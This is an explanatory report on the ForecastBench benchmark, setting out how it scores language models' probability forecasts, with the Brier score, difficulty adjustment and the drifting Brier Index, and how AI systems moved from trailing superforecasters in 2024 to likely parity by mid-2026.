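# ForecastBench leaderboard results, 2024 to 2026: language models against the public and superforecasters

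## How does ForecastBench turn forecasts into leaderboard scores?

ForecastBench is a running test of how accurately large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it and publishes leaderboards that rank the models alongside members of the public and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The human forecasts all date from one survey in July 2024, while new models join the leaderboards every few weeks. Every question has a yes/no answer, and every forecast is a probability of yes.

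Many benchmarks lose their value once their answers appear in models' training data. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced the test, that this can happen even with questions about recent events, because developers' cut-off dates for training data are imprecise and later stages of training can add newer facts. ForecastBench takes forecasts only on events that have not happened yet, so a model's training data cannot contain the outcomes.

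### One round

FRI's software updates a bank of candidate questions every night and draws a new set from it every two weeks. Each set has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, FRI's post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger on the benchmark's October 2025 relaunch.

The software creates dataset questions by filling in templates from data series, such as conflict records, economic statistics, share prices or Wikipedia pages. One from 28 September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. Market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, sites where people bet on events or forecast them. A Metaculus question in the same round asked whether US health authorities would report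 at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before the end of 2025.

Forecasters give one forecast for each market question, predicting its final outcome. For each dataset question they give up to eight, for dates from 7 days to ten years ahead, so the short-range forecasts count first and some from 2024 will not count until 2034. The 2024 question sets were larger than later ones, with 1,000 questions each. Half of these were combinations, in which a model had to give a probability for each way two events could turn out together (both, neither, only the first, or only the second). In their conference slides, Karger and colleagues put the total at about 11,250 forecasts per model per round.

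The software draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time for a human survey when there is one. It also records a freeze value for each question, which is the market price or the value of the data series at that time. The people surveyed in 2024 had these values, and some models get them too, although the values are ten days old by the due date.

Models have one day to answer each question set, which appears at 00:00 UTC on the due date, with forecasts due by 23:59:59, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, FRI's guide for outside teams. Karger and colleagues chose the short window, and in 2024 the large set, to stop teams from gaming the test or filling in the answers by hand. FRI publishes each team's forecasts a day later and begins to score them after two weeks. From then on, the software checks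 every night which questions have resolved and recalculates the leaderboards.

A new entry waits 50 days before it joins the main ranking, because FRI found that it takes about that long to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. Rankings can still change after that. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of FRI's code and data, cites FRI's finding that only around 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there after 50 days. An entry can't improve its rank by skipping hard questions, because it must cover 95% of the questions and the software fills each gap with a forecast of 50%.

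### The Brier score

All the rankings rest on the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events and four of them happen. The four events that happened score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each, the one that did not scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

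The score is strictly proper, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If each of those events truly had an 80% chance, forecasting 80% would give the best expected score, 0.16, compared with 0.20 for forecasting 100% and 0.25 for forecasting 50%.

In 2024 FRI could average these scores, because it compared people and models on the same 200 questions. That stopped working when new models joined in later rounds, because some questions are much easier than others. A swimmer who holds a world record will almost certainly still hold it next month, but whether a share price will be higher is close to a coin toss. A model that gets more questions about records therefore gets a better average without being any better at forecasting. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which tested several forecasting systems on past ForecastBench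 questions, attributes 62% of the variation in scores to the difficulty of the questions.

### Adjusting for difficulty

FRI's remedy, in use since the 2025 relaunch, is to subtract from each score an estimate of how hard the question was, and then to add the same constant to everybody's score. In Murphy's notation, slightly simplified:

adjusted score = (f − o)² − γ + C

γ is the difficulty of the question and C is the average difficulty across the pool. Adding C back puts the result on the familiar scale, where always saying 50% earns 0.25.

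On the tournament leaderboard, which includes the superforecasters in the 2026 parity claim, γ for a market question is the market's own squared error. If the market price was 60% on the due date and the event did not happen, γ is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, so their adjusted score is −0.11 before C is added back. A negative score at this stage means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecaster median (the middle forecast of those who answered each question) had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives the median an adjusted score of −0.0173.

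The due-date price is a slightly harder standard than the freeze value that forecasters saw, because it reflects ten more days of news. Across 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both, the due-date price scored 0.0767 and the freeze value 0.0843. An entrant who submitted the freeze value unchanged would therefore score about 0.008 worse than zero.

Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own results, with what statisticians call a two-way fixed-effects model:

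bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The Brier score b of forecaster i on question j is the sum of a term for the forecaster (α), a term for the question (γ) and an unexplained remainder (ε). The software fits all the α's and γ's together, which is possible because forecasters' question sets partly overlap.

Suppose model A scores 0.08 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while model B scores 0.16 on question 2 and 0.30 on question 3. A's plain average is much better, at 0.14 to B's 0.23, but B did better by 0.04 on question 2, the only question they share. The fit uses that gap as the difference in skill, which gives question 3 a very high difficulty estimate and puts B ahead by 0.04 after difficulty is removed.

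This is a reasonable way to compare two forecasters who had no questions in common when each shared hundreds with other forecasters. It assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone, and it depends on having other forecasters whose shared questions link the two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the top model on the leaderboard, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two were compared only through other models. FRI also excludes a model from the difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since its training cut-off.

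FRI tested the adjustment in simulations where the true ranking was known. Dominus reports that the adjusted score reproduced that ranking with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Dominus also found a flaw in the market version. When the market's squared error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so a forecaster who happens to get questions on which the market did badly receives some unearned credit. This hardly affects the superforecasters. Reweighting their questions to match the whole pool improves their score slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

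### Three leaderboards

| | Baseline | Tournament | Preliminary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | Models as released, without tools or market prices | Any method, including tools, market prices and combinations of models | New entries that have not yet reached the tournament board |
| Questions | Dataset and market | Dataset and market | Dataset only |
| Difficulty of market questions | Fixed-effects model | Market's squared error on the due date | Not applicable |
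| Waiting time | 50 days | 50 days | Until 225 dataset questions resolve, usually about 10 days |

The baseline leaderboard best shows progress in the language models themselves, because FRI gives them all much the same simple prompts and no help. FRI told Dominus that it uses the fixed-effects model to score their market forecasts because it would be unfair to judge them against a market price they could not look up. It also said it plans to retire this leaderboard.

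The tournament leaderboard measures how accurate AI systems can be by any means. A high rank there may reflect a good search tool or the market price in the prompt as much as the underlying language model. Some models have just copied that price. The overall score gives dataset and market questions equal weight, even though far fewer market questions have resolved. For the superforecasters, there are 57 market results and 521 dataset results.

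Outside teams usually see their first results on the preliminary leaderboard. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports entering two versions of Qwen3.6 at the end of August 2026, using two of the three entries that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) allows. By 16 September, 229 questions had resolved and could be used to score them. FRI's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, calls such early results robust, citing its stability analysis. But *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on this board in March 2026 and only one was in April. A lead on the preliminary board also provides no evidence about performance on market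 questions.

### The Brier Index, and why it drifts

Until early March 2026 the leaderboards showed adjusted Brier scores. FRI then switched to a scale that it considered easier to read:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has an index of 100, someone who always says 50% has 50, and someone who is certain and wrong every time has 0. The Brier score of 0.16 from the example above becomes an index of 60. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds warn in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* against reading the index as the percentage of correct answers. For example, a forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51.

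FRI's post first described the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. Two readers objected, and FRI published a correction on 5 March 2026. With a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |f − o|), which rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% scores 58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 70. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows. In FRI's example with ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to forecasting honestly, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions.

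The correction did not change the rankings, because the software averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. The superforecaster median's scores on 20 April 2026 illustrate this order. It scored 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions, and its overall index was 70.9. Converting both scores back to Brier scores, averaging them and converting the result gives 70.9, whereas averaging the two index scores directly would give 72.1.

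A bigger problem is that the index can change over time even when the underlying score barely does. The superforecasters' published market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, but their adjusted market score stayed at −0.0173 throughout the spring and summer, apart from a marginal change when one more question resolved in July. The score was stable because the superforecasters have not made a forecast since July 2024, and the difficulty of a market question on the tournament board is fixed once the question resolves.

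The cause is the constant C. It is the average squared error of the market over all resolved questions, and it rose as questions that the markets had predicted less well joined the pool. Dominus took the August value, 0.0769, from FRI's published files. Running the formula backwards from an index of 80.3 gives about 0.0561 for April. The rest is arithmetic:

April: 100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0561)) = 100 × (1 − √0.0388) = 80.3

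August: 100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) = 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6

Gaps between forecasters also shrink, because the square root rises more slowly as the number under it grows. A hypothetical entrant who always forecast the exact due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero, which converts to an index of 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August. The superforecasters' lead over that entrant would have fallen from 4.0 points to 3.3, even though nobody's accuracy had changed.

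So a market index of 76 in August 2026 is a better result than a 76 in April, and a chart that joins the two is misleading. A chart that starts before March 2026 is even more misleading, because FRI's leaderboard file switches from Brier scores to index values partway through without changing the column names. Readers can safely use the gap between two forecasters on the same day and the rank, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every score. Comparing gaps from different months requires the adjusted scores before C is added.

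## How did the models of 2024 compare with the public and with superforecasters?

The first ForecastBench results, from 2024, covered the GPT-4 generation of models, the best of which fell well short of superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The 2024 round still matters because it is the only one in which people and models answered the same questions at the same time. FRI has since rescored some of the 2024 models on other scales, so the raw Brier scores below are not comparable with later leaderboard figures.

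### The July 2024 survey

FRI drew 200 questions from the 1,000 that the models had to answer, roughly half market questions and half dataset questions. It recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. FRI first gave them a short survey with a few forecasting and comprehension tasks, and excluded people whose answers looked suspicious, for example because they came too fast.

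The main survey took an hour and paid each participant $10. Each person received 20 of the 200 questions at random. Because a dataset question requires eight forecasts, each person had to make about 90 forecasts, or one every 40 seconds. Each question received at least 40 answers, and 49 on average. The label "the public" fits this group only loosely, since three-quarters were under 35 and 31% lived in South Africa.

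The 39 superforecasters worked under much better conditions. They had nine days, a guaranteed $1,000 and bonuses for accuracy. Each started alone with 20 random questions. About halfway through, FRI moved them into a group stage, where they could read and discuss each other's forecasts and reasoning, then revise their own. They could also answer extra questions, and many did. Each question got eight answers on average, though some got only three. That average means each person answered about 41 questions, twice the number assigned.

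Karger and colleagues scored the median forecast of each group. The superforecaster score therefore reflects the pooled judgment of a few experts who had talked to each other, which is probably harder to beat than a typical superforecaster working alone. Both groups also saw the freeze values. For the question of whether 2024 would be warmer worldwide than 2023, for instance, the survey page showed the price on the prediction site Manifold, 75.66%.

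### The models and their prompts

The published list had 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They ranged from older systems such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were then new. FRI did not train them further and varied only the prompt and the information in it.

The simplest prompt, "zero-shot", asked only for a probability. The "scratchpad" prompt had the model rephrase the question, list reasons for no and for yes, weigh them, give a first probability, check it for over- or underconfidence, and then give a final one. A third version added summaries of recent news articles to the scratchpad. FRI ran each of the three with and without freeze values. It also built an ensemble that combined nine forecasts per question from three models and three prompts written by superforecasters.

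### The scores

Karger and colleagues published a preprint in September 2024, when only the 7- and 30-day dataset questions had resolved. The version for the 2025 ICLR conference adds results at 90 and 180 days. For each model, the table shows the setup that did best in the later version. It also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the market price.

| Forecaster | Prompt and information | Overall, 2024 preprint | Dataset, 2025 | Market, 2025 | Overall, 2025 (95% interval) |
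| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecaster median | Freeze values | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 (0.076–0.116) |
| Public median | Freeze values | 0.107 | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 (0.101–0.141) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scratchpad, freeze values | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 (0.099–0.146) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Zero-shot, freeze values | 0.116 | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 (0.105–0.151) |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot, freeze values | 0.113 | 0.167 | 0.096 | 0.132 (0.109–0.155) |
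| GPT-4o | Scratchpad, news, freeze values | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.105 | 0.133 (0.113–0.154) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scratchpad only | 0.124 | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 (0.113–0.158) |

The superforecasters were clearly ahead in both versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was level with the public overall. It was more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate on market questions, where members of the public could use the market price and their median pooled an average of 49 answers per question. Its forecast was more accurate than the superforecasters' on 31% of questions.

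Everyone's overall score is worse in the 2025 version, although scores on dataset questions improved. The superforecasters' score on dataset questions improved from 0.135 to 0.118 with the longer horizons included. Their score on market questions worsened from 0.051 to 0.074, even though the questions were almost the same (77 in the preprint, 76 later).

The likely cause is a scoring rule that FRI used at the time. Until a market question resolved, FRI scored forecasts against the latest market price instead of the outcome, and this gives lower numbers. If the price p is an accurate probability, the expected score of a forecast f against the eventual outcome o is:

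E[(f − o)²] = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

A forecast of 70% when the market price is 60% scores 0.01 against the price. If the event has a 60% chance of happening, the same forecast scores 0.25 on average against the outcome, because the outcome's variance adds 0.24. As questions resolved, their scores began to include this variance.

The provisional rule also favoured forecasters who stayed close to the market price. In the preprint, the public scored slightly better than the superforecasters on market questions (0.048 against 0.051), and a dummy entrant that copied the due-date price beat both with 0.037. In the 2025 version, the dummy scored 0.073, the superforecasters 0.074 and the public 0.089. By August 2026, the superforecasters were ahead of the price on the questions that had resolved. The early market scores therefore understated the superforecasters' skill.

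### Where the gap was

Karger and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its best setup, with the superforecasters by horizon and by topic. The superforecasters did better at 7 days (0.076 against 0.093), 30 days (0.121 against 0.163) and 180 days (0.082 against 0.110). Claude did better at 90 days (0.151 against the superforecasters' 0.172). This is weak evidence that Claude is especially good at that range, because all the 90-day dataset forecasts were for the same day in October 2024, and one surprising day on the stock market could affect many of them.

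By topic, Claude was slightly ahead of the superforecasters on environment and energy, where the dataset questions were on subjects such as the temperature at French weather stations. In the published figures, its largest deficit was in economics and business, where it scored 0.224 to their 0.134. That gap may be unreliable, because at least one of the topic figures is probably wrong. The superforecasters' topic scores average 0.088 when weighted by the number of results, but the main results imply about 0.111.

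### Why overlapping intervals can hide a clear difference

The intervals for the superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, but Karger and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the difference. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand tries.

Each interval measures how much one forecaster's score might change with a different sample of questions. Much of that change comes from the difficulty of the questions, which affects both forecasters alike. A paired bootstrap cancels out this shared effect. It draws a random sample from the existing questions, with repeats allowed, scores both forecasters on it and records the gap between their scores. It does this many times, and the spread of the gaps shows how much the comparison depends on which questions are sampled.

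Suppose forecaster A scores 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40 on three questions and forecaster B scores 0.03, 0.12 and 0.42. The averages are 0.17 and 0.19, and both would have very wide intervals. But B is worse by 0.02 on every question, so every redraw gives a gap of exactly 0.02. In general:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the two forecasters do badly on the same questions, the larger the last term and the more precise the comparison. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.010 for the superforecasters and 0.012 for Claude. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.016, and the gap of 0.026 would not reach the usual threshold for significance. A p-value below 0.001 requires a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more between the scores.

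All of this requires shared questions, which later models do not have with the superforecasters.

The test also treats questions as independent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the results look more certain than they are, but doubt that it changes the conclusion, given the variety of sources. The concern is fair for dataset questions, because a single question about a share price produces results at four horizons that will often go the same way. The preprint had fewer results, and its evidence was weaker even before allowing for this problem, with p-values of 0.009 for the public and 0.01 for Claude.

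### What helped the models

Giving the models market prices improved their scores most. The best setup without prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the scratchpad, scored 0.136 overall. Adding prices improved its score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107. Its score on dataset questions stayed at 0.138 because, according to the slides by Karger and colleagues, the two setups differed only on market questions. GPT-4 Turbo with the zero-shot prompt improved more, from 0.137 to 0.095 on market questions.

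These models would probably have done even better by copying the price they were shown. The dummy entrant scored 0.073 on the same questions. Its price was ten days newer, but Dominus's later comparison estimated that those ten days improved the score by only about 0.008. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from models moving away from the price in the wrong direction or too far.

News made little difference on the human question set, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score went from 0.122 to 0.127 and GPT-4o's from 0.137 to 0.133. On the full 1,000 questions, the scratchpad entries with prices got worse when FRI added news, from 0.123 to 0.143 for Claude and from 0.128 to 0.137 for GPT-4o. These results apply to only one retrieval system, however. It used GPT-4 to write search queries and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo to select and summarise relevant articles, so the forecasting models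 never chose what to read.

With prices available, the scratchpad improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the human set from 0.131 to 0.122 but worsened GPT-4's from 0.132 to 0.150.

### Combination questions

The models did particularly badly when they forecast two events together. FRI had not asked people these questions, so it calculated their answers by multiplying the forecasts they gave for each event. If someone gave 60% to one event and 50% to another, FRI recorded 30% for both, 30% for only the first, 20% for only the second and 20% for neither. This method treats the events as unrelated, which puts the human forecasts at a disadvantage when the events are related.

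With combination questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. The human scores fell because spreading probability over four outcomes produces lower Brier scores. Giving 25% to each outcome scores 0.1875, while giving 50% to a single event scores 0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still rose, from 0.122 to 0.131. The superforecasters' lead over the best model doubled, from 0.026 to 0.054.

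In an extra analysis in the preprint, Karger and colleagues set aside the models' own answers to the combination questions and multiplied their separate forecasts instead, as they had done for people. The best model's score improved from 0.119 to 0.086, close to the public's 0.083, while the superforecasters had 0.068. So most of the extra gap came from how the models handled joint probabilities.

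### The ranking on all 1,000 questions

The full set, half of it combination questions, gives a more precise ranking of the models because it has 6,389 results instead of 498. In the 2025 version, the best entry from each of the leading models scored as follows:

| Model | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.123 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.134 |
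| Claude 3 Opus | 0.139 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.142 |
| GPT-4 | 0.147 |

All seven models used the market price. Six also used the scratchpad prompt, while Claude 3 Opus did best with the zero-shot prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4 Turbo was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and the two had tied at 0.113 in the preprint.

These were also the only models to beat the dummy entrant, which forecast 50% on every dataset question, used the market price for the rest and scored 0.149. The best version of the ensemble did worse than the dummy, at 0.155, and its dataset score of 0.242 was barely better than always forecasting 50%.

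### Two projections of parity

Karger and colleagues used the 2024 scores to estimate how much models would have to improve to match the superforecasters. They fitted one straight line relating the scores to the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted another relating the scores to the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

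| Predictor | Level at which the line reaches the superforecasters | 95% interval | Correlation with Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1406 | 1346 to 1633 | −0.68 (p = 0.003) |
| Training compute | 6.49 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸ FLOP | −0.67 (p = 0.046) |

By these lines, either 100 more Arena points or ten times as much compute went with a Brier score about 0.03 lower. The published Arena equation, 0.506 − 0.000298 × rating, reaches 0.096 at a rating of about 1376, not 1406, though both values lie inside the interval.

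Both projections were rough. The top of the compute interval is almost 900 times the bottom, and both projections assume that the trend among 2024 models would continue beyond the best of them. Training compute also doesn't account for search tools or combinations of models, which the leading system in FRI's July 2026 announcement used.

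## How did models pass the public and approach superforecasters in 2025 and 2026?

When FRI relaunched ForecastBench in October 2025, language models had overtaken the public but still trailed the superforecaster median by 0.020 on the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. By July 2026 the best system was so close to the superforecaster median that FRI's test found no significant difference between them. For most of that time the leading AI entries came from outside teams, whose systems gave models search tools, ran them repeatedly or combined several models.

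Table rows that use different scales or question types are not comparable. Index values also drift over time, so the gap between scores in the same row is more informative than the scores themselves.

| Date | Measure | Superforecaster median | AI entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score, overall | 0.081 | GPT-4.5 (best): 0.101 |
| January 2026 | Adjusted Brier score, overall | about 0.085 | Grok 4.20 preview and Cassi (tied for best): 0.102 |
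| March 2026 | Brier Index, overall | 70.6 | Grok 4.20 preview and Cassi (tied for best): 67.9 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3 | Best entry: 75.8 |
| 6 July 2026 | Brier Index, overall | 69.3 | Foresight-v3 (fourth on the board): 67.7 |
| 10 August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | Cassi: 76.6 |

### Past the public

The public median ranked second in 2024, behind the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues reported at the relaunch that it had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The superforecasters were still first, so 20 model entries had moved ahead of the public. Some of these entries were probably the same model with a different prompt.

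Models had to improve only a little to pass the public, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already level with the public in 2024 and the public's forecasts have stayed the same since.

The gap to the superforecasters was harder to close. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the best model with a score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from 0.25 to 0 and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131, so the remaining gap was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which had taken almost two years.

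GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, largely because it copied the prices in its prompt. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions. The ranking was slightly out of date because models only joined the board 50 days after their first forecasts. GPT-5 had made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 but was not due on the board until 20 October.

### The xAI and Cassi systems

FRI opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams that autumn. By January 2026, two of their entries shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. One was an early version of Grok 4.20 from xAI, and the other came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. Both were ahead of FRI's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

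xAI's method was simple. It gave Grok the question and the model's standard tools, which search the web, search posts on X and run Python code. Grok made eight separate forecasts, and xAI submitted their average.

Averaging helps for a mathematical reason. If f̄ is the average of n forecasts, then:

(f̄ − o)² = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − o)² − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The Brier score of an averaged forecast equals the average score of the separate forecasts minus their variance. Suppose one run gives 60% and another gives 80% to an event that happens. They score 0.16 and 0.04, for an average of 0.10, while their averaged forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The gain is larger when the forecasts disagree more, which is a reason to combine different models as well as repeated runs of one model.

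Cassi's system had more stages:

1. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. The system retrieves current information through Tavily, a search service, and keeps what is relevant and recent.
3. Several models forecast the question. In this entry they were o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. On market questions, the system compares that forecast with the market price. If they differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and can change it.

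o3 and GPT-5 both ranked lower when FRI ran them on their own, so Cassi's advantage came from what it built around them. The last step mattered a great deal. Bastani and colleagues report that the version with it scored almost 0.01 better than the version without it. If that refers to the overall score, in which market questions have half the weight, the improvement on market questions was almost 0.02. Without the price check, Cassi would have been about 0.027 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.017. The superforecasters had market prices too.

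The same two entries were still the best AI systems in March, when Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index. The superforecasters scored 70.6 on it and the two systems scored 67.9, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103. The superforecasters' Brier score had been 0.081 in October and had worsened since, although their forecasts were the same. Grok's 0.102 in January was therefore at least as good a result as GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October, since it was 0.003 closer to the superforecasters' score at the time.

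### Spring and summer 2026

The next advances came on dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had dropped below them by 13 April. On the tournament leaderboard, the superforecasters still led on both question types. Their lead was large on market questions, where they scored 80.3 and the nearest AI entry scored 75.8. Good Judgment converted these figures to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI entry's error was about 50% larger.

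AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). On 29 June Cassi moved ahead of them on market questions. FRI says no model had done this before, though it also lists an anonymous entry that was above the superforecasters by mid-July. Cassi had kept the general design described above, but improved how the system gathers and organises information and connected it to more relevant data sources.

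The superforecasters were still first overall on 6 July, with an index of 69.3. The company Lightning Rod (2026) reported that its own model, Foresight-v3, was fourth with 67.7. Foresight-v3 is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Its Brier score, converted from the index, was about 0.010 worse than the superforecasters', a smaller gap than the best systems had in March.

The change on market questions was much faster than earlier progress. Because the index drifts, the better comparison uses adjusted scores before FRI adds the constant C. With April's value of C, about 0.0561, the best AI entry of that month scored:

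(1 − 0.758)² − 0.0561 = 0.0025

The positive result means the entry was slightly less accurate than the market. By 11 August Cassi's score was −0.0220, according to Dominus, an improvement of about 0.025 in four months. At the rate FRI had measured for market questions in October 2025, 0.015 a year, that improvement would have taken about 20 months.

Some of this may be luck, since the top entry among hundreds was probably somewhat lucky. The 95% interval for Cassi's score runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055, but even at the unfavourable end, the improvement since April would be about 0.008, or six months of progress at the old rate. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is less certain. They scored −0.0173, so the difference was only 0.0047, while each interval was about 0.035 wide.

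### FRI's statement of likely parity

FRI announced on 16 July 2026 that several AI systems likely matched superforecasters. Two weeks earlier, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) had argued that purpose-built AI systems could now forecast better than the best people, and FRI presented its results as a response.

The claim is based on a bootstrap test of the overall scores, in which a p-value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence that the superforecasters were better.

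| Entry | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, first entry | 0.16 |
| xAI, second entry | 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If the normal approximation holds, Cassi was about 0.2 standard errors behind the superforecasters, and the other three were about one standard error behind. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 1.6 standard errors. The evidence for parity is much stronger for Cassi than for the others. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest superforecaster lead that the test was too weak to confirm.

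The leaderboard's test of whether superforecasters are significantly better than an AI system was weak. Lightning Rod noted that the leaderboard listed "no" in that column for the top few AI systems, and that Foresight-v3's score lay inside the superforecasters' confidence interval. But Foresight-v3 was still 0.010 behind the superforecasters, or about eight months of progress at the rate FRI had estimated in January. The comparison is less precise than the one in 2024 because the 2026 systems share no questions with the superforecasters.

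FRI said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts from 2024 age. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* develops this objection further.

The preliminary leaderboard suggested that the AI lead on dataset questions would grow. Seventeen submissions were above the superforecasters there in July, up from only one, Google DeepMind's "green-tree", shortly before. The top three all came from Torchcast, which told FRI that it uses several AI agents to analyse a question, gather evidence and develop different views before settling on a probability. It combines its own models with commercial ones. The 17 submissions are not all independent, since one team can enter several versions of a system, but the increase is hard to explain by luck alone.

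In the last known standings, from 10 August 2026, Cassi led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. Later evidence comes from a separate test on the forecasting site Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus scores forecasts differently, so the sizes of these gaps can't be compared directly with those on ForecastBench, but the AI systems caught up over roughly the same period.

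### How far behind are ordinary models?

None of the four entries in FRI's p-value list was a model run by FRI with its own simple prompt. In January, FRI's runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all behind the entries from xAI and Cassi. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were due to join the leaderboard in late February. If they joined on time, neither had taken the lead by early March.

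For August 2026 there are figures on market questions only. FRI runs its models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| FRI's model runs with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| FRI's model runs without the price (median) | 51.5 |

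Without the market price, the typical model was barely better than always forecasting 50%. These models have no search tool, so they cannot know what has happened since their training data ends, and many market questions depend mostly on those recent events. The figures are also medians across many runs, so they are weak evidence of how well the newest OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model would do.

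In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated on 19 November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. This is an informed commentator's estimate, not a leaderboard result. At the 2025 rate of progress, six months would lower a model's Brier score by about 0.008.

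The two groups are also less distinct than they look. xAI's entry was a general model with its ordinary tools, run eight times. A chatbot with web search is closer to xAI's system than to FRI's simple prompt, so the score of 51.5 probably understates the accuracy ordinary users can get from one.

### Projections of parity

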